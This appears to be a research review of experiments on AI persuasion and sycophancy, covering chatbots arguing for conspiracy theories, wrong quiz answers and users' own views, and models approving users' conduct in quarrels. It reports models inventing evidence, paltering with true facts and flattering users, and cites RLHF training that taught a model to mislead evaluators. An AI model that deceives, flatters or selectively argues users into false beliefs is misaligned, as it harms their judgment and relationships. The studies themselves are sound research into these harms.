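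Follow-up experiments suggest that specific facts are what persuade people. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The chatbot still reduced belief when it announced that it wanted to change people's minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It had no effect when it had to persuade people without counterevidence. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 presidential election. A conversation that answered their particular claims lowered their confidence more than a simple statement that the claims were incorrect.

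Facts persuade people more when they address what those people have said. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that, in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, conversations with a language model reduced belief in new conspiracy theories more than a fixed fact sheet did.

A chatbot may also be able to change minds without presenting evidence. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* reports that people became less convinced of their beliefs after talking to a chatbot that only prompted them to reflect on the uncertainties in those beliefs.

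Committed believers have presumably heard before that they are wrong, so they learn little from hearing it again, but a specific answer to their own evidence gives them something new to consider. Barbara persuades Andy about Steve's girlfriend this way, and Sperber and colleagues would count that as vigilance working properly. But the chatbots in these experiments argued against claims that were mostly false. To find out whether people can tell when to be persuaded, researchers also have to make a chatbot argue for false claims.

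### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it, and the researchers compared participants' belief before and after. A fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory started at about 55 out of 100. It fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the chatbot argued in favour, but the difference in size was not statistically significant. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.9 points and rose by 11.9.

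One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99 per cent confident and wanted people to stand up to those in power. The researchers then had a second chatbot rebut the false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10 per cent.

People in the first study also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against (4.11 against 3.84 out of five) and said they had learned more from them. They found the chatbot more collaborative when it argued in favour, but no more biased. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest this is because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so arguing against one challenged their judgment. The second study found the same pattern. But the paper is inconsistent, because its analysis of all four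 studies together shows higher ratings for the chatbots that argued against the theories.

Arguments against the theory had more effect than arguments for it on some measures. In the first study, 16 per cent of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. In a fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory changed what they were willing to post much more than arguments for it did. Perhaps people check more carefully when their own reputation is at stake, as the person at the photocopier did when the request was for 20 pages.

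### True facts, false conclusion

In the third study, which is the most relevant to one-sided evidence, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The share of its claims in favour of the theories that were clearly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.6 points.

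This was partly because GPT-4o did not always follow its instructions. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to support a theory, it did not really argue for it, and often argued against it while presenting accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it was still 64 per cent as effective as it had been without the instruction.

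Mostly true statements can support a false belief, but less effectively than invented ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. It is hard to catch because a fact-checker checking the answer line by line finds nothing to correct.

The fourth study tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were instructed to argue for the theory.

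| Model | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Among the others, the models that invented more were not more persuasive, but the models differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence.

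In the first study, correcting the false claims afterwards reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. People also learned then that the chatbot had misled them, so both source and content vigilance could have contributed. Outside an experiment, nobody tells people this when the conversation ends.

### More claims, less accuracy

People might be persuaded by a few decisive facts or simply by a large number of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most evidence on this. In its experiments, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared these participants' opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

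Of the persuasion instructions tested in one study, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Telling a model to appeal to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

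Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. In an average conversation of nine minutes, 25 claims would mean a new one about every 20 seconds, including the time people spent typing, so nobody could have looked them all up.

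The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points instead of the average 9.4, and that almost 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate instead of 16 per cent.

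The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. A model that has to give 25 relevant facts instead of ten may run out of accurate ones. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

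The researchers also did not vary the number of claims on its own. A model told to use facts may sound more expert or explain itself better too. But if the number of claims is what persuades people, a long answer could persuade them without being right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) had already found that evaluators approved more wrong answers from a model after it was trained on people's approval. Mistaken approval rose much less when the researchers rewarded only correct answers.

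### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quiz questions have known answers, so they allow a better test of whether people can tell good arguments from bad. In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people answered ten questions with two possible answers each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the right answer on a random half of the questions and the wrong answer on the rest, and human partners earned money if they persuaded the quiz taker. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

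The table shows how often people chose each answer when their partner argued for it. The last two columns give rough estimates of sensitivity and threshold, calculated from those shares. The row for people who worked alone shows how often they chose right and wrong answers without hearing an argument.

| Partner | Chose the right answer | Chose the wrong answer | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
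| None | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Claude | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

People could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well with a partner as without, but they became more willing to accept whatever their partner said, and more so with Claude than with a human. Liu and colleagues also report how often people complied with their partner, and those figures differ slightly from the ones used here. Based on those figures, sensitivity would be about 1.3 with Claude and 1.4 with humans, and the threshold for accepting an answer would still be lower with Claude.

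Claude's arguments got past people's vigilance by the test at the start of this report. A partner who is wrong half the time gives people no reason to lower their threshold for accepting what it says, and the quiz takers would have scored about as well if they had ignored it. But everyone with a partner heard arguments, so the experiment can't show how many would have followed a bare assertion such as "it's the first one".

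Some of Claude's advantage may have come from style. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally". People complied more when their partners used more of these words. Claude's greater use of them accounted for part of its advantage, but they may simply go along with other features of its writing.

The quiz takers did learn. At the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed humans, but this gap shrank by about one point per question. The decline was clear when Claude argued for the wrong answer (1.6 points per question) but not statistically significant when it argued for the right one. After people had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. Resisting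 a human persuader in the same way made no significant difference.

DeepSeek v3 produced a similar pattern in a second experiment. But people could catch the AI only when they were already confident of the right answer, so a quiz taker who didn't know the answer would have learned nothing from a bad argument.

### What people check when they hear a reason

There is good evidence that people respond to reasons. A chatbot that argued without counterevidence changed no minds about conspiracy theories, and invalid explanations were less effective at making people believe false headlines. People also pay some attention to who is arguing. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot was less persuasive to people who had been told it was politically biased. But *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello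 and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories even when those people thought they were talking to a human. The facts seem to matter more than whether they come from a machine.

But people also respond to reasons they cannot check. GPT-4o increased people's belief in false conspiracy theories about as much as it decreased it, and the quiz takers accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

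Both results fit coherence checking, in which listeners can only compare a reason with what they already believe. A reader who knows nothing about Planned Parenthood's plans for Raleigh has no belief that the claim about the bus tour could contradict, but he would have noticed at once if the explanation had said that the organisation opposed abortion. Vigilance therefore filters out reasons that are obviously false or irrelevant, and a language model can easily produce reasons that are neither.

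People have to accept many facts they can't check, so it would be too harsh to say they were fooled by form here. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate even though the models were trying to persuade, so believing any single claim was reasonable. The greater danger is treating 25 claims as 25 independent pieces of evidence when a model selected them all to support the same conclusion. Batista and Griffiths' ideal reasoner makes the same mistake with number sequences.

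Most of these experiments had the AI argue against the participant's opinion or assigned it a side at random, so they provide only indirect evidence about agreement. People usually examine welcome arguments less closely than unwelcome ones, which suggests that a false argument would get through more easily if it supported their view. But it would also have less room to change their opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive settings shifted opinions by 15.9 points overall but by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

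Reasons may also add less when people already agree. Committed believers in a conspiracy theory need specific evidence to change their minds, but a plain yes may satisfy someone who only wants a belief confirmed. Well-argued agreement could pose the most risk to people who lean towards a view without being sure of it, like the participants in the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, who started near the middle of the scale. Every chatbot in those experiments gave reasons, so the results can't separate the effect of argument from the effect of being agreed with. Rathje and colleagues come closer to separating them by testing one-sided facts and validation individually.

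## Does an agreeing AI make people more certain or more extreme?

A short conversation with a chatbot that takes their side can make people more certain of their political opinions and more convinced that they behaved well in a quarrel. The effect is small for political opinions and looks much larger for quarrels, but researchers measured the quarrel effect against a chatbot that told people they were in the wrong.

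### Opinions on gun control and abortion

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans in the first experiment said how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. They then had a short conversation with GPT-4o and answered the same questions again.

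One group talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to validate and affirm their view. Another talked to a version instructed to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. A third discussed gun control with ordinary GPT-4o, and a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

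*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot raised the extremity of attitudes, meaning their distance from the middle of the scale, by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and Rathje and colleagues report that it also lowered certainty. Naveed and Fain still cited the first version of the preprint in November 2026, so these figures are probably current.

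These changes are small. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the beliefs of people who discussed conspiracy theories with GPT-4o shifted by 12 to 14 points, but those people had chosen theories they were unsure about. Many Americans already have firm views on gun control, which leaves less room for change.

Nobody can check whether participants moved towards the truth on political questions like these. But each sample had roughly similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, who tend to disagree about gun control, and the agreeing chatbot supported whichever view it was given. The average suggests, but doesn't prove, that both sides became more certain. If they did, they can't both have had good reason to, because they had heard arguments for opposite views.

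Ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. The first experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to agree, not what most people would have experienced discussing gun control with the ordinary version. The ordinary version may still have had an effect, since each group had only about 270 people and the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than 2.68 points.

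The agreeing chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is a clearer sign of unearned confidence than a change of opinion, because people learn almost nothing about how their empathy compares with others' from a few minutes' talk about immigration. A small study by Rządeczka and colleagues suggested that self-doubt helps people notice bad advice. If so, this added confidence could make people easier to mislead later.

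### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeing chatbot usually both tells people that their view is reasonable and gives them facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated these two behaviors in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). Some agreeing chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated the participant's view. The disagreeing chatbots likewise argued either with or without facts.

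When the chatbots supplied facts, people ended up with more extreme attitudes after agreement than after disagreement. Iyer reports no difference between agreement and disagreement when the chatbots supplied no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts changed people's attitudes and certainty, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation.

If that is right, people who tell their assistant to stop flattering them may gain very little protection. The assistant would be less enjoyable to use but would still pick facts to suit them.

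The result also fits Batista and Griffiths's model, in which a user becomes overconfident by treating examples chosen to match his view as a random sample. A compliment contains no evidence about gun control, so it gives him no reason to change his mind.

As in the number game, checking the facts is not enough, and people also need to be vigilant about the source. That vigilance seems to have failed here, because participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although the agreeing ones had been instructed to take the participants' side.

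They are partly justified, because someone with good reasons for a belief should think a little less of a source that contradicts it, as the doctor should with an unwelcome study. But Democrats and Republicans can't both have been right about gun control, and a person who looks for bias only in sources that disagree will never notice it in a source that flatters them.

The evidence that the effect comes from facts rather than validation is weaker than the evidence that agreement has some effect. Iyer reports the difference between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots that used facts, so some of it may come from people who moved towards the middle after hearing facts against their view. Finding a difference with facts and none without them is also weaker evidence than directly testing whether the difference is larger with facts. With 1,183 people divided among at least four groups, the experiment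 could have missed a modest effect of validation alone.

### How much more often do chatbots approve?

Ordinary chatbots may be more inclined to take sides when people ask about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested this on 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people other users had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions.

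Their best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is easy to misread because it is in percentage points. On the requests for advice, the human answers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39 per cent of cases. A 49 per cent increase would take that to 58 per cent, but figures in the October 2025 preprint show that the models averaged 87 per cent, more than twice the human rate.

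Stanford (2026) explains that the 49 per cent covers the requests for advice and the Reddit posts together. That fits an average of the two gaps, 48 and 51 percentage points. A relative figure can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the researchers chose only posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed, so the human rate was zero. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports the 48-point gap on requests for advice as "48 percent more than humans did", which understates it. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that the models were twice as likely as humans to endorse the user. That is about right for the requests for advice, but the article attributes it to the Reddit posts.

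These rates also leave out most of the answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues counted only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, because the people checking the labels could not reliably agree on whether the others were neutral or implied approval. The table uses the preprint's counts to show the results for the requests for advice with every answer included.

| Who answered | Explicitly approved | Explicitly disapproved | Neither |
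|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| The 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models approved about twice as often as humans, but differed more in how rarely they disapproved. GPT-4o disapproved in 2 per cent of its answers, so someone who asks it about a dozen plans and hears no objection has learned very little about the plans.

The human answers came from professional columnists and the highest-rated replies on Reddit. They may be blunter than what most people would hear from a friend, which would explain part of the gap.

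On the Reddit posts, the models judged the poster not at fault in 51 per cent of cases when they could give only a verdict, and in 56 per cent when they wrote a full answer. They endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions, such as lying about when documents were sent, but there was no human comparison for these. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them.

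### Being told you were in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such approval affects people. In the first two, participants each imagined themselves in one of four disputes. The disputes came from Reddit posts whose writers were at fault according to Reddit users but not according to GPT-4o.

In one scenario, a man spends Christmas at his brother's house three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. He quietly tells his parents that his own wife is six weeks pregnant, then tells his siblings when they become suspicious. His brother's wife hears the news and cries for the rest of Christmas. Participants read a reply telling the man either that he was not in the wrong, because sharing joyful news is natural and he had tried to be considerate, or that he was in the wrong and had been inconsiderate.

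They then rated on a seven-point scale how far they were in the right. They also rated how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change something about themselves.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version was instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, but both were polite.

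The average ratings in the table are rough, since they are calculated from the differences and percentages that the paper reports.

| Experiment | People | In the right, after approval | In the right, after disapproval | Effect of approval on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral reply | 804 | 5.3 | 3.3 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI named as author | 801 | 5.1 | 3.6 | −1.03 |
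| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | 5.2 | 4.2 | −0.49 |

All of these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. In the live chat, the 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.81 to 1.26 points for the effect on feeling in the right and −0.75 to −0.22 points for the effect on willingness to repair.

People also preferred the approving replies, rating their quality 9 to 15 per cent higher. In the first and third experiments, people were 13 per cent more willing to come back with similar questions after approval. They also trusted the AI's ability 6 to 8 per cent more, and its morals and honesty 6 to 9 per cent more. Participants in the first experiment read a reply that contradicted Reddit's verdict, but they did not know what that verdict was.

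Approval without factual evidence seems to have had an effect here, but validation alone apparently did not make political attitudes more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment. One possible reason is that people who ask whether they behaved badly want to know how their actions look to somebody else, so a chatbot's verdict is part of the answer, while its opinion on abortion tells them much less about abortion. The researchers studying conflicts had also selected ambiguous ones on which people might change their minds, and few people are that undecided about abortion.

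The effect found in the live chats is easier to apply to ordinary assistants than Rathje and colleagues' results. When Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the special instructions, both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the version instructed to approve. Ordinary GPT-4o therefore seems to have been more willing to tell people they had treated a friend well than to push them further towards their side on gun control.

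### A friendlier tone

The first experiment also tested whether a reply has more influence when it sounds human. Half the participants read a neutral version, and the other half read a warm version, rewritten in the tone of a close friend and beginning with words like "Hey there". The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval in each style. The figures for warm replies are calculated from the results in the preprint.

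| Rating | Effect of approval in a neutral reply | Effect of approval in a warm reply |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in its morals and honesty | +0.61 | −0.02 |

Tone did not significantly change the effect on people's judgment of the dispute. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, a warm tone could have strengthened or weakened the effect on how much people felt they were in the right by up to about half a point, much less than the two points that approval itself produced.

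Trust followed a different pattern. Approval made people trust the AI more when its reply was neutral, but hardly at all when it was warm. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in moral trust was statistically significant. The pattern resembles Sun and Wang's finding that when people discussed self-driving cars, agreement seemed least genuine when it came with compliments.

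People may have exercised some source vigilance. They did not consider a chummy reply that also took their side more honest, as one would expect if they suspected it of trying to please them. But any such suspicion did not make them less convinced that they were in the right. Making an assistant sound more formal would therefore not reduce the influence of its approval, and might remove one of the signs that lead people to question its motives.

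### The same words from a person or a machine

In the second experiment, everyone read a neutral AI-written reply, and the only difference was that some people thought another person had written it. This made no significant difference to how much the reply influenced them, as in the study of labels by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues. Approval made people feel more in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, whoever they thought had written it.

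Participants did think less of the supposed AI. Compared with people who believed they were reading a human's advice, they rated its quality 0.64 points lower, its ability 0.56 points lower and their moral trust in it 1.09 points lower. These are sizeable gaps on scales of about seven points, so participants clearly took the label into account when they judged the source.

The replies also gave reasons, such as the man's efforts to keep the news quiet, that participants could judge for themselves, as Andy did with Barbara's. If they found those reasons convincing, it was sensible not to care much who had written them. So we can't safely conclude that source vigilance worked but had no effect on belief.

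In that case the weakness lies in content vigilance, and some evidence suggests it failed to catch the omission of the other person's point of view. In the live chats, the approving chatbot raised that point of view in fewer than one in ten replies, while the disapproving one did so much more often. Someone who hears several good reasons for leaving his sister out of a party, and nothing about how she felt, has little to weigh against them. He probably knows how it feels to be left out, but like the man with the gas heating, he hears nothing to remind him of it.

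This explanation is tentative because the researchers analysed the conversations only after they had found the main effect, and they did not test whether mentioning the other person would have removed that effect.

### When the adviser seems objective

Participants in the second experiment also rated how objective the adviser was. The more objective they considered it, the more its approval strengthened their belief that they were in the right (interaction coefficient 0.72) and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship (−0.52).

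Together with Rathje and colleagues' finding that agreeing chatbots seem unbiased, this suggests that agreement makes a chatbot look fair, which in turn makes its agreement more persuasive. Listeners are right to give more weight to an unbiased source, but here they may be judging the chatbot's fairness by whether it agrees with them.

However, people were not assigned to see the adviser as objective, and they could judge its objectivity only after reading its reply. Some may have called it objective because it had already convinced them. An experiment could settle this by first giving people reliable information about how often a chatbot sides with its users, and then showing them its advice.

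Cheng, Lee and colleagues also write that participants frequently described the approving AI as objective, fair or honest. But few of the written reflections counted in the preprint described it that way, and the disapproving AI received such remarks about as often. The count probably underestimates how many people held this view, since they could have thought it without writing it down. Rathje and colleagues found a large difference when they measured perceived bias. The results may differ because Rathje and colleagues' chatbot discussed politics, where people expect bias, while Cheng, Lee and colleagues' discussed a private quarrel.

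In the first experiment, the effect on feeling in the right was also stronger among people with a favourable attitude to AI, but the live chats did not confirm this. Personality and demographic differences did not explain the main results either, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues think almost anyone could be susceptible.

### Agreement compared with disapproval

The replies that Cheng, Lee and colleagues call non-sycophantic were not neutral. One told the man in the pregnancy dispute that such insensitivity probably helped explain why his sister-in-law was not close to his family. In the live chats, the disapproving version had instructions to condemn whatever the user had done, so its verdict was fixed in advance, as was the approving version's.

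The experiments therefore measure the difference between people who heard approval and people who heard disapproval, not how far each group had moved. After approval, the average self-rating was about 5.2 in all three experiments, whether the dispute was people's own or imaginary. After disapproval, the average ranged from 3.3 to 4.2. The gap was smallest in the live chats because people who discussed their own behaviour still rated it fairly highly after the chatbot had condemned it.

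Nobody asked participants in the live chats how far they felt in the right before they read a reply, so the difference between 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval could have come from approval, disapproval or both. In Rathje and colleagues' work, which had a control group, disagreement accounted for almost half of the gap in extremity (2.28 points out of 4.96), though opinions on gun control may not be a good guide to family quarrels.

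The researchers acknowledge the missing baseline and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, which would have made those replies a poor midpoint. This suggests that an assistant can reassure people just by not objecting. A group that received no reply would have avoided the problem, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* uses a comparison of this kind.

Approval could be harmful even if it doesn't change people's views at all. Reddit users thought that the person in each imagined dispute was in the wrong. If honest advice would have led that person to apologise, an assistant that says nothing critical deprives them of that advice. This harm differs from making people more certain, and it doesn't require their vigilance to fail, because they never hear the objection.

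The live chats are harder to assess in this way because the researchers chose conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, and did not try to establish who was at fault. Some participants had probably behaved well, and the disapproving chatbot may have talked them into apologies they did not owe.

Every imagined dispute in the experiments involved someone whom Reddit had blamed. The results therefore show that people tend to follow the AI's reply, but not whether they become worse at telling good conduct from bad. They might have followed a false accusation just as readily as false reassurance. To show that approval gets past vigilance in the sense of the earlier test, the experiments would also have needed disputes in which Reddit had not blamed the person.

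Willingness to repair is also only a stated intention. As a partial check, the researchers had participants in the imagined disputes write a message to the other person. After disapproval, 75 per cent of the messages contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent after approval, when participants had just read that they had done nothing wrong. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than ticking a box, but nobody sent these messages, and the instructions asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong.

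Each participant in both research programmes read one reply or had one brief conversation. Repeated agreement could strengthen the effect, or people could learn to discount it, as the quiz takers gradually did with Claude's arguments. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week experiment and reports changes in how people approached their closest relationships. This is evidence that an agreeing chatbot can influence people beyond a single conversation, but it concerns how they feel about talking to others, not whether they become more certain of their views.

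## Why do some experiments find that agreeing AI makes people more moderate?

An ordinary chatbot that mostly takes people's side can still lead them to make more moderate decisions than they would have made without it. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann found this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) by comparing people who talked to a chatbot before deciding with people who talked to nobody. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments on quarrels had no group that talked to nobody.

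### Thirty decisions

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions, picked at random from a set of 30. These included how much money to put into a stock fund, how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser, and whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. Most of the decisions involved real payments. The researchers took the set from earlier work by Enke and colleagues and dropped only one task, so they could not pick decisions that seemed likely to produce a particular result.

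Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some chats used an ordinary version, which was told to be friendly and answer in about two sentences. Others used a more sycophantic version, which was also told to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". Over the ten decisions, everyone experienced all three conditions. Each chat began with a ready-made message describing the decision and the participant's leaning, which most people sent unchanged.

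Conlon and Schwardmann then had another model check which of 201 listed considerations came up in each chat. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised were supporting ones. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 59 points and 77 per cent.

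### From a leaning to a choice

In one task, people chose how many tables of numbers to commit to, earning 25 cents for counting the 1s in each. One participant was leaning towards more tables. The ordinary chatbot replied that this could increase their earnings, but warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than people expect. It later calculated that 20 tables would earn five dollars and take 20 to 40 minutes, and the participant committed to ten.

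Another participant was leaning towards fewer tables and talked to the more sycophantic version. It called the leaning sensible, agreed that tedious work is draining and never mentioned the money. The participant committed to four tables.

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarisation as the difference between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. The figures below are invented. They apply the average effect across all 30 tasks to the counting task, and assume that choices in that task have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of six tables.

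| Before deciding | Leaned towards more | Leaned towards fewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 10.0 tables | 4.0 tables | 6.0 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 9.3 tables | 4.6 tables | 4.7 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 9.9 tables | 4.1 tables | 5.8 |

The ordinary chatbot brought the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together, closing about a fifth of the gap. People on both sides moved by similar amounts. After the more sycophantic version, the gap was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no chat, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.10 smaller to 0.04 larger, so this version can't have driven choices much further apart on average.

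The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the effect was at least marginally significant in ten of these. It widened the gap at a similar level of significance in only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. One such result in 30 could easily be chance.

The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high because three of the tasks had only two options. When most people who lean one way already choose the matching option, even random changes of mind will bring the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with ratings of certainty, the overall reduction was about 0.13.

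Few researchers expected these effects on people's choices. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 85 per cent correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82 per cent thought that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart. Only six experts predicted both that it would moderate choices and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect.

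### How a mostly agreeing chatbot can moderate people

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised points that participants had overlooked. Suppose it gives five reasons for the option someone favors and three against it. If that person had already thought of four of the supporting reasons but none of the opposing ones, they learn one new reason for the option and three new reasons against it.

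This fits Sperber and colleagues' account of coherence checking. The participant who leaned towards more tables surely knew that repetitive work gets tedious, and the chatbot's warning brought it to mind. The man with the gas heating got no such reminder about hot coffee.

The results count against two other explanations. If people had become more moderate because they saw through the chatbot's agreement and reacted against it, more sycophancy should have had a larger moderating effect, but it had a smaller one. Extra time to think doesn't seem to explain the effect either, since the effect was no larger in tasks where people took longer.

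There is little sign that participants discounted the supporting points because they expected flattery. The ordinary chatbot moderated the views of people who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI about as much as everyone else's.

Another possibility is that chatbots tend to suggest compromises. In the sample conversations that Conlon and Schwardmann print, the ordinary chatbot asked someone who preferred a savings account whether an 80/20 split would feel better, and the participant put exactly 20 per cent into the stock fund. It suggested 40 to 50 per cent as a middle ground to someone reluctant to pay into a shared pot, and that person paid in just over half. These are only a few examples, but they show how a chatbot could moderate people's choices without improving their judgment.

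On the seven tasks that had correct answers, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the ordinary chatbot than with no chat. They also became 0.14 standard deviations more certain of their answers, which seems reasonable since their answers were better. The paper doesn't report errors separately for people who started out leaning the right way and those who started out leaning the wrong way, so it can't show whether the chatbot made people better at telling good advice from bad.

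On these tasks, the more sycophantic version raised certainty by 0.17 standard deviations but reduced errors by only 0.04 or 0.10, depending on the analysis. The difference in accuracy between the two versions may be due to chance. On the other 23 tasks, the more sycophantic version made people clearly more certain than the ordinary version did (0.19 versus 0.12 standard deviations).

### Will chatbots become more sycophantic?

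The ordinary chatbot's effect would matter less if most assistants were more sycophantic than it is. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their ready-made opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and rated the first replies. All 54 raised more supporting than opposing considerations. However, about two-thirds were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbots in the experiment, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. They found no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024, though the comparison doesn't include models released after May 2026.

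This experiment found no sign that users' preferences would push companies towards more sycophancy. Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

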